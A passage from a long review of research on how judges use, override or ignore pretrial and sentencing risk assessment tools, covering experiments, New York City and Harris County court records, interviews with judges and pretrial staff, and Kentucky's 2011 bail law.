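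They wrote four versions and assigned them at random. The defendant was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The file either included risk assessment information, which put him at moderate to high risk, or left it out. The information was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the paper at length, gives the probability that judges would choose jail or prison:

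| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Judges were about 14 percentage points more lenient toward the poor defendant when they did not have the risk information, and about 17 points harsher toward him when they did. The reversal held after Skeem and colleagues accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

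The risk information changed each man's probability of incarceration by about 15 points, but the two changes almost cancelled out, so the average for both defendants was about 53 percent with or without it.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that a judge may see the laborer's poverty as a partial excuse when thinking about blame, but as a danger sign when thinking about future crime. The technician has no such excuse, but the technician's job and education may reassure a judge thinking about future crime. Most judges consider both blame and risk, and the score may have drawn their attention toward risk.

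This resembles the change in weighting that Green and Chen found among laypeople, but we can't tell from the judges' decisions alone whether the same thing happened. Green and Chen point out that the judges may instead have estimated risk differently. Skeem and colleagues also raise this possibility, suggesting that stereotypes could have led judges to read the same score as more alarming for the poor man.

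The result is hard to explain as judges simply learning from the score. Judges who assessed risk only from the file would presumably have thought the technician safer than the laborer, so learning that both men were at moderate to high risk should have counted more heavily against the technician. Instead, he became less likely to go to jail or prison.

However, the finding needs replication. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected wealth to matter but had not expected its effect to depend on the risk information. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 85 judges, and each figure in the table has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. All the judges sentenced versions of a single case, and Skeem and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other offenses, low-risk defendants, or cases in which the judge has less discretion.

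If the effect is real, it complicates the question of who is in control, because the score could change sentences without any judge deferring to it. Each judge could weigh the whole file and sincerely regard the sentence as their own, even though the score had changed how they viewed the defendant's poverty. Leaving the final decision to the judge does not protect against this. The judges without risk information weren't neutral either, and whether their sentencing was fairer depends partly on whether poverty should reduce a sentence.

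### What written cases leave out

A participant who gets a hypothetical case wrong sends nobody to jail and faces no criticism from the press. Small payments don't recreate those pressures well, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether judges use recommendations to share blame. The experiments are also short. Participants in Green and Chen's 2019 study spent about 20 minutes on the task, while a judge may use the same tool for years and learn to rely on it or ignore it.

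Real cases also contain much more information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory participants usually see only consistent, relevant facts, whereas judges must also deal with police reports, victims' statements and other material of uneven value. For this reason, Skeem and colleagues expect both wealth and risk information to matter less in a courtroom. But race could have a stronger influence there, because a judge often sees the defendant and knows their name, while Green and Chen's participants read only a word for the defendant's race.

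Professional habits could weaken a tool's influence. Green and Chen cite research in which experts took less advice than other people did, and a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. But judges in experiments show many of the same biases as laypeople, including anchoring. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using laypeople by arguing that judges' varied experience would complicate the comparison. However, random assignment spreads such differences across the groups, as it did in Skeem and colleagues' study, and courts need to know about judges' habits.

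The selective labels problem also remains. Green and Chen checked participants' accuracy using only defendants whom real judges had released. Their figures therefore don't directly measure accuracy for the defendants whom judges detained, who are the most likely to be affected by a release recommendation.

Newer experiments have filled few of these gaps. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two sentencing experiments with laypeople and found no preference for deferring to human judges' opinions over AI's, or the reverse. This counts against the idea that people automatically trust or distrust advice because it comes from a machine, at least when they act as jurors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review describes the effect of advice in the laboratory as modest, but it cites only the two 2019 experiments for this.

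The design of an experiment may affect its results even when the judges and cases are real. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from an earlier experiment on judges' decisions to simulate judges whose behavior depends on how researchers assign cases to the group with the tool. It then measures how far the tool's estimated effect moves from the original result. For example, a judge who sees a score in nine cases out of ten might treat it as routine, while one who sees it only occasionally might study it closely. An effect measured under one pattern of use may therefore not hold once a court gives judges the score in every case.

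## Court records on how often judges follow the tool

Courts that give judges a recommendation in every case often record what the judge then decided. Researchers can compare the two across thousands of real defendants to see how often judges override the tool, in which direction and for whom. They can't tell from this comparison how much the advice influenced the decisions.

### New York City from 2021 to 2023

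In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 arraignments, the hearings at which the city's judges first decide on release. Before the hearing, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview people in the courthouse cells and calculate a score from 0 to 25. A higher score means the person is more likely to attend every court date. The score uses seven factors, including earlier warrants (usually for missing court), recent convictions, pending charges and housing.

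The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer then receive one of three recommendations: release on own recognizance, "consider all options", or anything except release on own recognizance. The tool predicts only court attendance, which fits New York law, which bars judges from setting bail or detaining people based on a perceived danger to the public.

| | Violent felonies | Nonviolent felonies | Misdemeanors |
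|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on own recognizance | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judges followed that recommendation | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Judges followed a recommendation against it | 96% | 89% | 75% |

When the tool recommended releasing a defendant on their own recognizance in a violent felony case, judges overrode it with bail or detention 41 percent of the time and with supervised release 29 percent of the time.

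Even among people with violent felony charges and the top score of 25, only 39 percent were released on their own recognizance. Yet across all charges, 96 percent of released people with that score attended every court date. Judges followed the recommendation in 48 percent of violent assault cases but only 11 percent of firearm and weapon cases.

Court attendance does little to justify overriding the tool because a charge is violent. Among released people whom the tool had recommended for release on own recognizance, 92 percent of those with violent felony charges attended every date, slightly more than the 90 percent average. The tool's designers had also already allowed for judges' caution. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation depends on the charge, and a violent felony requires a higher score, so judges who override the tool because of the charge are adding to the caution already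 built into it.

The law is part of the reason judges override the tool, however. New York's statute requires judges to consider many factors, some of which are not in the tool. Since 2022, they have had to consider in every case whether the person has a history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who overrides the tool in a gun case may be trying to follow the statute.

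### Counting the same facts twice

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to facts that the score already includes. When the tool recommended releasing someone on their own recognizance, judges followed it less often if the person had earlier warrants, a recent conviction or a pending case. They were also about half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses.

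Suppose a past warrant lowers a defendant's score by four points, from 25 to 21. The tool still recommends release on own recognizance, because a score of 19 is enough for any charge. If the judge then sets bail because of the warrant, it has counted twice, once in the score and once in the judge's decision. Green and Chen's lay participants seemed to double-count arrests and convictions in the same way.

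But a judge could make the same decision without double counting. The recommendation treats everyone above the cutoff alike, although their chances of attending court differ. The attendance rate was 96 percent for a score of 25 and 93 percent for a score of 23 or 24. It must have been lower for the rest, since the average for everyone recommended was 90 percent. A judge who demands more certainty than the tool's designers did could accept the score of 21 as accurate and still consider it too low. That judge would be disagreeing with the designers about how much risk to accept, not misjudging what the warrant predicts.

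Judges followed the recommendation less often as scores fell. In violent felony cases, the rate dropped from 39 percent at the top score to 29 percent at 23 or 24 and 17 percent at 19 to 22. Either double counting or a stricter cutoff would produce this pattern. But judges overrode the tool in 61 percent of violent felony cases with the top score. Double counting can't explain those overrides because the defendants had lost no points for warrants, convictions or housing, so the charge is a more likely reason.

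### The racial gap in overrides

Disparate deviation means overriding a tool at different rates, or in different directions, for different groups with the same recommendation. In New York, the tool recommended release on own recognizance for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77 percent of white defendants with violent felony charges. Judges responded to those recommendations differently:

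| Decision when the tool recommended release on own recognizance, violent felonies | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on own recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Some of this gap may come from differences between the cases. Goh and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people with similar recorded charges, criminal histories, housing and other characteristics. The gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 to 9 percentage points for release on own recognizance, and from 15 to 6 points for bail or detention. They attribute the reduction to judges counting certain facts twice. But the model also adjusted for the charge, the borough and the year, so the drop from 17 to 9 doesn't show how much came from double counting.

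The larger and smaller figures measure different things. The 17-point figure is the racial gap among defendants with the same recommendation. The smaller figures exclude the part of that gap that arises when judges give extra weight to criminal history and housing, which the tool had already considered. If Black defendants have more past convictions on average, that extra weight widens the gap even when a judge treats everyone with the same record alike. Goh and colleagues therefore say that their results do not necessarily indicate overt racial bias.

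The remaining 9 points may reflect unequal treatment, facts missing from the data, or both. The Criminal Justice Agency supplied broad charge categories instead of specific charges, and one category combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping. The gap between truly similar cases would be smaller than 9 points if Black defendants more often faced the more serious charges within a category, and larger if they more often faced the less serious ones. The data also lacked the prosecutors' bail requests, which older research suggests strongly influence judges.

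Gender made an even larger difference. After similar adjustments, women with violent felony charges were 17 percentage points more likely than men to be released on their own recognizance when the tool recommended it. Racial gaps in overrides have also appeared in Kentucky, where, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

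A judge may have learned something in court that nobody wrote down, which could justify almost any override. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tested this defense in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Within a given courtroom and shift, New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The records of defendants whom lenient judges released therefore put a limit on how often those whom a stricter judge detained could have missed court if released. They then asked whether any unrecorded information could make each judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

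The test suggests that, for at least 20 percent of the city's 25 busiest judges, no unrecorded facts could justify their pattern of decisions. This result assumes that such facts, including a defendant's family circumstances, matter to judges only because they help predict whether the defendant will return to court. It also comes from cases between 2008 and 2013, before the current tool and bail law. The test concerns mistaken predictions rather than race, so it can't explain the remaining 9 points.

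### Differences among judges

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the research organization RAND, measured how often individual judges followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of the judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

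When judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. A judge's age, previous occupation and the area they represented all helped predict departures. But half of the variation among judges was unrelated to anything Anwar and colleagues observed about them.

Judges who most often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who least often followed them, but defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Anwar and colleagues estimate that if the judges who followed the tool least did so more often, more people could be released and racial disparities would shrink, with no effect on public safety.

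This comparison partly avoids the selective labels problem because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained. It still requires the two groups of judges to have had similar cases. The estimate also assumes that strict judges who changed their habits would get the same results as judges who already release more people, but those judges may be better at spotting the exceptions.

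A lenient judge would match most release recommendations even without reading them. RAND's findings are therefore stronger evidence that courts could safely release more of the people a tool rates low-risk than that the tool guided the judges who released such people.

Lenient judges can easily appear to be deferring to the tool. In nonviolent felony cases in New York City, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of recommendations to release defendants on their own recognizance, compared with 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges also followed only 67 percent of recommendations against such release, compared with 91 to 97 percent in the other boroughs. Bronx judges released more people on their own recognizance whatever the tool recommended.

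How often judges follow a tool can also change while the tool stays the same. In nonviolent felony cases in Queens, judges followed 50 percent of recommendations for release on own recognizance in 2021 and 40 percent in 2023.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether judges looked at the recommendations. When the city was updating the tool, ideas42 (2021), an organization that applies behavioral science, distinguished judges who ignore the assessment from judges who read it and disregard its advice, but both leave the same record. Rempel, one of the audit's authors, spoke of "limited reliance on it in felony cases" (quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*), though the data show only limited agreement. A comparison with judges who have no tool would help to measure reliance, but the Criminal Justice Agency has given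 New York's judges recommendations of some kind since the 1970s.

### Harris County and its bail schedule

Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, had an even lower agreement rate. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas examined how the county set bail for people accused of misdemeanors. The county's Pretrial Services department scored defendants on 17 factors and often recommended a personal bond, under which a defendant owes the bail amount only after missing court. Hearing officers then made the decision, and in 2015 they refused a personal bond in 66.3 percent of the cases where the department had recommended one.

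| Recommendation in 2015 | Defendants | Personal bond refused |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bond with standard supervision | 9,388 | 56.3% |
| Personal bond with extra conditions | 4,816 | 84.8% |
| No recommendation | 11,935 | 96.9% |
| Detain | 4,716 | 97.1% |

Hearing officers almost always refused personal bonds when the recommendation was to detain (last row), but they refused them just as often when they had no recommendation, so the advice to detain may have changed very little. They refused much less often when Pretrial Services recommended a personal bond. Either those recommendations had some influence, or the department had picked out the people whom hearing officers would have released anyway.

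The hearing officers rejected the tool's advice and mostly followed a bail schedule, rather than making careful judgments of their own. The county's judges had written the schedule, which set a bail amount for each charge and criminal history and usually required payment before release. According to the plaintiffs' expert, whose figure the court accepted, the officers kept to the scheduled amount in 88.9 percent of misdemeanor cases. Hearings took place by video link and typically lasted one or two minutes, and defendants almost never had a lawyer.

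The tool had serious faults, and some overrides would have been sensible. Not owning a car and not having a landline each added a point to a person's score, as much as a past failure to appear. Two hearing officers testified that they discounted high scores that came from signs of poverty. But only 2.9 percent of the personal bonds granted in 2015 went to people whom the tool rated high-risk. The chief hearing officer testified that she could not keep track of how often she rejected a recommendation. The court gave little or no weight to the officers' claims that they considered each case carefully, and trusted the county's statistics over their impressions.

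### Whether overrides make decisions harsher

Judges can override a recommendation by being harsher or more lenient, and a combined count hides which they did. Comparing the total number of each is also misleading, because a tool that nearly always recommends release leaves judges few chances to be more lenient. The fairest comparison is between the rate at which judges reject lenient recommendations and the rate at which they reject harsh ones.

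| Cases | Judges rejected advice to release | Judges rejected advice against release |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, violent felonies | 70% | 4% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | 49% | 11% |
| New York City, misdemeanors | 17% | 25% |
| Harris County, misdemeanors | 66% | 3% |

"Release" means release on own recognizance in New York and a personal bond in Harris County. In New York felony cases and Harris County misdemeanor cases, most overrides were harsher than the tool's recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts this pattern if judges fear an outcry when a release goes badly. The same pattern would appear if judges ignored the tool and were strict for other reasons.

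*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found overrides in the opposite direction in a large southeastern county that used the PSA. Pretrial officers there turned the scores into recommendations for 8,486 people. The local grid never recommended detention, but the officers could, and they did so for 78 percent of the defendants. Judges released 55 percent of the people the officers recommended detaining, and detained only 19 percent of those the officers recommended releasing. Overall, decisions matched recommendations in 53 percent of cases. Because the officers recommended detention so often, the judges' overrides made the system more lenient.

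In the southeastern county, unlike in New York, the racial gap was already present in the advice. Officers recommended detention for 80 percent of defendants of color and 66 percent of white defendants. Judges detained far fewer people in both groups, 41 percent and 28 percent, but left the gap of about 14 points nearly unchanged. After adjusting for PSA scores, charges, age and sex, Bechtel and colleagues found no significant difference between white defendants and others in how often judges overrode the advice in either direction. In New York, the tool's advice was nearly equal across groups and the gap appeared in the judges' responses.

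Harsh overrides are a particular problem for a tool that is supposed to reduce detention. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency lists reducing detention among the aims of the city's updated tool, along with keeping court attendance high and reducing racial disparities. If judges reject the lenient advice and accept the strict advice, such a tool could increase detention. Suppose that without a tool, a judge would release 45 of the 80 defendants whom the tool would recommend for release and 5 of the other 20. If the judge then uses the tool, follows every recommendation against release and leaves all other decisions unchanged, the number of people released falls from 50 to 45.

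Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, found little evidence that detention became shorter or release without payment more common after a large southeastern county adopted a risk assessment tool. They attribute this largely to judges, who often replaced the tool's recommendation with something more punitive, especially for Black and Latino defendants. These harsher decisions frequently included a financial condition.

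Binding rules have had clearer results. Harris County settled the lawsuit in 2019 and adopted a court rule that ended secured money bonds, which require payment before release, for most misdemeanors. The ODonnell Monitor (2026), which reports on the settlement, finds that most people arrested for misdemeanors now go free promptly without a bail hearing. Hearing officers still decide cases that may involve a danger to the public, such as those alleging family violence.

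In New York, too, bail-setting and pretrial detention fell sharply after a law restricting bail took effect in January 2020, according to Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). The pandemic disrupted the courts within weeks, so the law may not explain the whole decline. But New York's law and Harris County's rule both removed options that judges could previously choose against a tool's advice.

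## Interviews and courtroom observation

Court records show how often judges depart from a tool's advice but rarely show why. Researchers can interview judges about whether they read the score and what they made of it, and can observe how they discuss it in court. As in *Loomis*, a judge's own account is weak evidence of how much a score influenced a decision, but it can help explain why a tool has little effect or what judges use it for.

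### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative sentence. The tool adds up points for age, gender, the current offense and the person's record to produce a score from 0 to 18, which the judge never sees. If the score is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form contains the words "Additional Information". The judge should read this as advice to order a presentence report on the defendant's background. If the score is in the middle, the box contains "NA".

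*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes interviews with 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

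For the tool to change a sentence, a judge had to notice the recommendation on the form, order a report they would not otherwise have ordered, learn something from it, and then sentence differently. The interviews suggest that the process could fail at every step. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. None of the judges wanted to change when they ordered reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.

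Following the advice could also hurt the people it was meant to help. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a minor sentence. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Pruss traces much of this to how the state designed and introduced the tool. The legislature ordered the tool in 2010. Between 2017 and 2019, the sentencing commission received more than 100 pieces of public testimony, nearly all hostile, and many critics warned that the tool would worsen racial bias. The commission still had to carry out the legislature's order, so it removed the most controversial parts one at a time. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version kept only the prompt to order a report, which offended fewer people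 but left judges with almost nothing to use. The commission had promised six months of training, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed their information campaign. At least one judge gave the training only partial attention, attending an online session in the background during an interview with Pruss.

Researchers often attribute such behavior to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms because of a lack of confidence in them. Pruss accepts that distrust was important in Pennsylvania, particularly among the public, but finds that it was not the main reason judges ignored the tool. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these objections mostly came up later in the interviews, when she asked about concerns. A small majority of the judges supported risk assessment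 at some stage of the criminal process, and even enthusiasts ignored this tool. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed tool that the county's probation department already used.

Pruss took part in campaigns against such technology, and members of an activist group helped her write the interview questions. But the commission's analysis supports her main finding, since judges did not order reports at a different rate after the tool arrived. Her sample also probably overrepresented judges who knew about risk tools, because some judges declined to take part, saying they knew nothing about this one.

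Pennsylvania's judges kept control of sentencing, and the legislators who ordered the tool got almost nothing from it. Because the tool gave judges hardly anything to defer to, this result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a prominent risk score or a recommendation to detain.

### Other reasons for resistance

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, studied three American criminal courts and one French one, and found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools available to them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Many doubted the reliability of tools that private companies had built for profit. Her study, *Algorithms in practice*, describes legal professionals dragging their feet, gaming the tools and criticizing them openly.

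In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. They attribute resistance in both places to resentment among staff, who feared that the technology would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. Pruss saw some fear of devalued skills in Pennsylvania, particularly in Philadelphia, but the tool there did not monitor judges. A court that wants judges to use a tool would therefore need to know why they are not using it. Better training might help judges who cannot find the recommendation, but it would do little for judges who think the court is using the tool to monitor them.

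### Scores that judges cite when they agree

Judges in bail hearings have more use for a score because they have little time and often little information. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges by video between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges worked in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The courts used different tools, and hearings typically lasted about five minutes. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court and interviewed pretrial officers, defense lawyers and prosecutors for context.

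Most of these judges used the scores selectively, relying on them only when they were helpful.

One reason was lack of time. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said that a high score made him look for what had caused it. But he also described running into court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the score, from which he could tell whether the prosecutor was likely to ask for detention. Another judge, Williams, found very high and very low scores the most useful and saw little value in middling ones. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory also implies that middling scores help least.

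Judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with what the tool counted. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long record had produced a high score. She rejected the recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. She was just as willing to reject low scores, especially in cases involving extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than normal. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant was charged with battery involving an extended magazine, and the defense lawyer argued for release because of his client's low score. Garcia interrupted to order detention, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

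Public criticism was a third influence. Judges in the Southern court described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed by declaring that "the decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When a score was politically inconvenient, judges routinely said they were deciding "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

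Lawyers also use risk scores selectively. Robson (2024) describes advocates in New Jersey's detention hearings who oppose the scores but find ways to use them for their clients. A defense lawyer has good reason to mention a low score and omit a high one, since the job is to argue for one side. Selective use is more troubling in a judge, whose stated reasons are supposed to explain the decision.

### A justification that may not be a cause

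If a judge cites risk scores only when they support the decision, the scores can appear to drive decisions they did not affect. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases based only on the charge, detaining 40 people and releasing 60. By coincidence, 25 of those detained have high scores and 45 of those released have low ones. The judge cites the score in these 70 cases and says "despite the score" in the other 30. The transcripts would then include the score among the reasons for 70 percent of the decisions, though it affected none of them.

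It can be hard to tell whether a score influenced a decision or only justified it. Judge Hall told Esthappan that he sometimes uses the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". He may have already decided to release the defendant and then cited the score as the most acceptable reason. Or he may have been willing to release the defendant only because the score gave him cover, in which case it changed the decision through the shared blame that Albright describes. A courtroom observer would hear the same thing in both cases, and Hall himself might not know which was true.

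The trial judge in *Loomis* cited the risk scores at sentencing but, when ruling on a later motion, said the sentence would have been the same without them. Both statements could be true if judges often use scores to support conclusions they have already reached. But then the reasons judges give in court would be a poor guide to how they decided, and appeal courts rely on those reasons to review their decisions.

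Esthappan concludes that risk scores, which policymakers promote as a limit on judges' discretion, actually expand it by giving judges another respectable way to justify what they want to do. The interviews support this fairly well. Esthappan also argues that judges mainly use scores to legitimize harsh decisions, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Hall cited scores to justify release against a victim's wishes, and Garcia rejected a high score that she thought exaggerated the danger. Esthappan did not measure how often judges used scores to support harsh or lenient decisions, or whether using them changed who went to jail.

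### How far to trust judges' own accounts

Both interview studies are small, and the judges chose whether to take part. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15. Esthappan interviewed 27, or 44 percent of the judges handling pretrial hearings in the four courts. That is a high share for such research, but four courts cannot represent the whole country.

Judges also have an interest in appearing independent, because exercising judgment is their job. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed said unprompted that judges "don't want to be told by anybody what to do", yet none of the nine thought this was true of themselves. Seven said they sentenced better than their colleagues. People this confident in their own judgment may underestimate how much a score affects them.

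Judges also face pressure in the opposite direction, because courts now expect them to base decisions on evidence. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. In New York City's nonviolent felony cases, judges followed only about half of the recommendations for release on own recognizance. The survey covered other courts, so its respondents may have described their own decisions accurately, but the gap is a reason to check such claims against court records.

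Judges are more credible when they admit something that makes them look less independent or less careful than when they claim to be independent. Brown had nothing to gain by saying he sometimes skips the file and reads the number, and Hall began his remark about justification with "If I'm being honest". Courtroom observation also supports the interview evidence, since Esthappan saw Garcia do in court what Garcia had described in her interview.

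### Discretion before the judge sees the score

Even a judge who reads every file carefully depends on the people who prepare it. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools move discretion to "less visible—and therefore less accountable" parts of an organization rather than removing it. In a court, these include the offices where staff enter data, calculate scores and write reports. Brayne and Christin also found that people who resented the tools sometimes obscured the data that went into them.

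Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) describes this work in detail, drawing on interviews with 74 people, most of them pretrial staff, and visits to eight jurisdictions. Much of the research took place in Virginia, where all pretrial agencies use the same tool and officers usually interview defendants in jail. One of the tool's factors is whether the defendant has a job. One officer told Riley that 20 hours of work a week was enough, whether or not the person paid tax on the income. Another officer in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs.

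The first officer would therefore count a defendant who does 25 hours of odd jobs a week as employed, and the second would count the same defendant as unemployed. If the defendant's score is near a cutoff, the recommendation could depend on which officer was working that day. The judge may see "unemployed" on the report without learning what the officer meant by it.

Some officers adjust the inputs deliberately. One said they would go back to the answers on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, and "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The officer sometimes kept the more favorable answer if it seemed legitimate. A judge who followed the resulting recommendation would partly be deferring to the officer, even though the recommendation seemed to come from a statistical tool.

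Virginia's officers can also override the recommendation openly by giving the court a written explanation. Under state guidelines, they should do so in no more than 15 percent of cases, but they can add comments about the defendant without recording an override, which lets them influence the judge while staying under the limit. Elsewhere, a pretrial manager arranged for judges to receive her supervisors' own written accounts of defendants along with the official documents.

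Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's pretrial staff suspected that some jail officers falsely reported that defendants had refused an interview, to avoid arranging one. A public defender told Riley that courts hold it against defendants when a note says they were uncooperative, so a false report could hurt a defendant at a hearing the jail officer doesn't attend.

The officers and agencies that advise judges worry about blame too. One officer said they would always recommend against releasing someone charged with rape, whatever the tool advised, so that any decision to release would be the judge's. The officer said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." Another agency added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect any employee's opinion. A judge who cites that recommendation to justify a release is relying on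 advice that the agency has publicly disowned.

None of this proves that the tools moved discretion away from judges. Police officers and probation staff decided what to put in the file long before courts had risk scores, and Riley did not compare the same offices before and after they adopted one. Officers can also use their discretion to correct a tool's mistakes, such as by recognizing steady work that a rigid definition would miss. But a tool can turn an officer's judgment into part of a number, which makes that judgment harder for a judge to notice and question.

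Central scoring removes some of this variation. In Kentucky, staff in state-run call centers calculate the PSA, which requires no interview. But pretrial officers there also write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, and Riley notes that they can use these reports to persuade a judge to override the recommendation. A judge could regain some control by asking how an officer reached a particular answer, but that is difficult in a five-minute hearing, and in some courts that officer is not in the room.

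## Kentucky before and after recommendations were introduced

A court that adopts a risk tool usually introduces scores and recommendations together, so researchers cannot tell which changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its judges had access to computed risk levels for years before June 2011, when a new law attached recommendations to those levels.

### The 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since the 1970s. In 2011 it used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

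*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points for each answer. A pending case added 7 points, far more than any other factor. A defendant with a pending case who had also missed a court date (2 points), had a misdemeanor conviction (2) and lacked a verified local address (2) would score 13, which is moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and make the same defendant high risk.

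Judges heard the defendant's risk level but not the total score. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges.

The legislature passed House Bill 463 (HB 463) after a decade in which the state's jails and prisons had filled up and strained its budget. Starting June 8, 2011, the law changed these phone calls in two ways. It required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and it recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring.

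The law is worded more firmly than "recommended" suggests. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" low-risk defendants released on their own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. Moderate-risk defendants must get the same terms, but the court must also consider extra conditions such as drug testing or GPS monitoring. The section did not originally mention the risk tool, so a judge could hear that a defendant was rated moderate risk, decide that the defendant was a flight risk, and set money bail without violating the section. A later version does mention the tool.

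Judges could override the recommendation with little effort. They had to give a reason, but according to Albright, saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. HB 463 required written reasons only in narrower situations. Under one provision, defendants who stayed in jail earned a $100 daily credit toward their bail, and a judge who denied someone release under that provision had to explain why in a written order. The section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes titled *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* imposed a similar duty for drug charges where conviction could lead to presumptive probation.

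The recommendations called for a large change in practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had forgone money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The legislature was using the tool to ask for more lenient decisions as well as better-informed ones.

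### Early gains that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, measured the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's account of the study (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

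Actual releases changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of four. Within a couple of years, the state's release rate was lower than before the reform. Stevenson's 2018 study also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased.

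Some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released 37 percent this way, overriding the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time.

The later fall in the release rate may exaggerate how far judges returned to their old habits. HB 463 also required police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many misdemeanors. If fewer people with minor charges reached the jail, the release rate among the rest could have fallen without any change in how judges treated cases. But this explanation doesn't fit the early rise in releases without money bail, which happened after the same change in policing.

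Stevenson found that rural judges responded to the law more strongly than urban ones. Because rural defendants in Kentucky are mostly white, white defendants benefited more from the law at first. Stevenson found no effect of the law on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across regions.

### Two sources of the racial gap in bail

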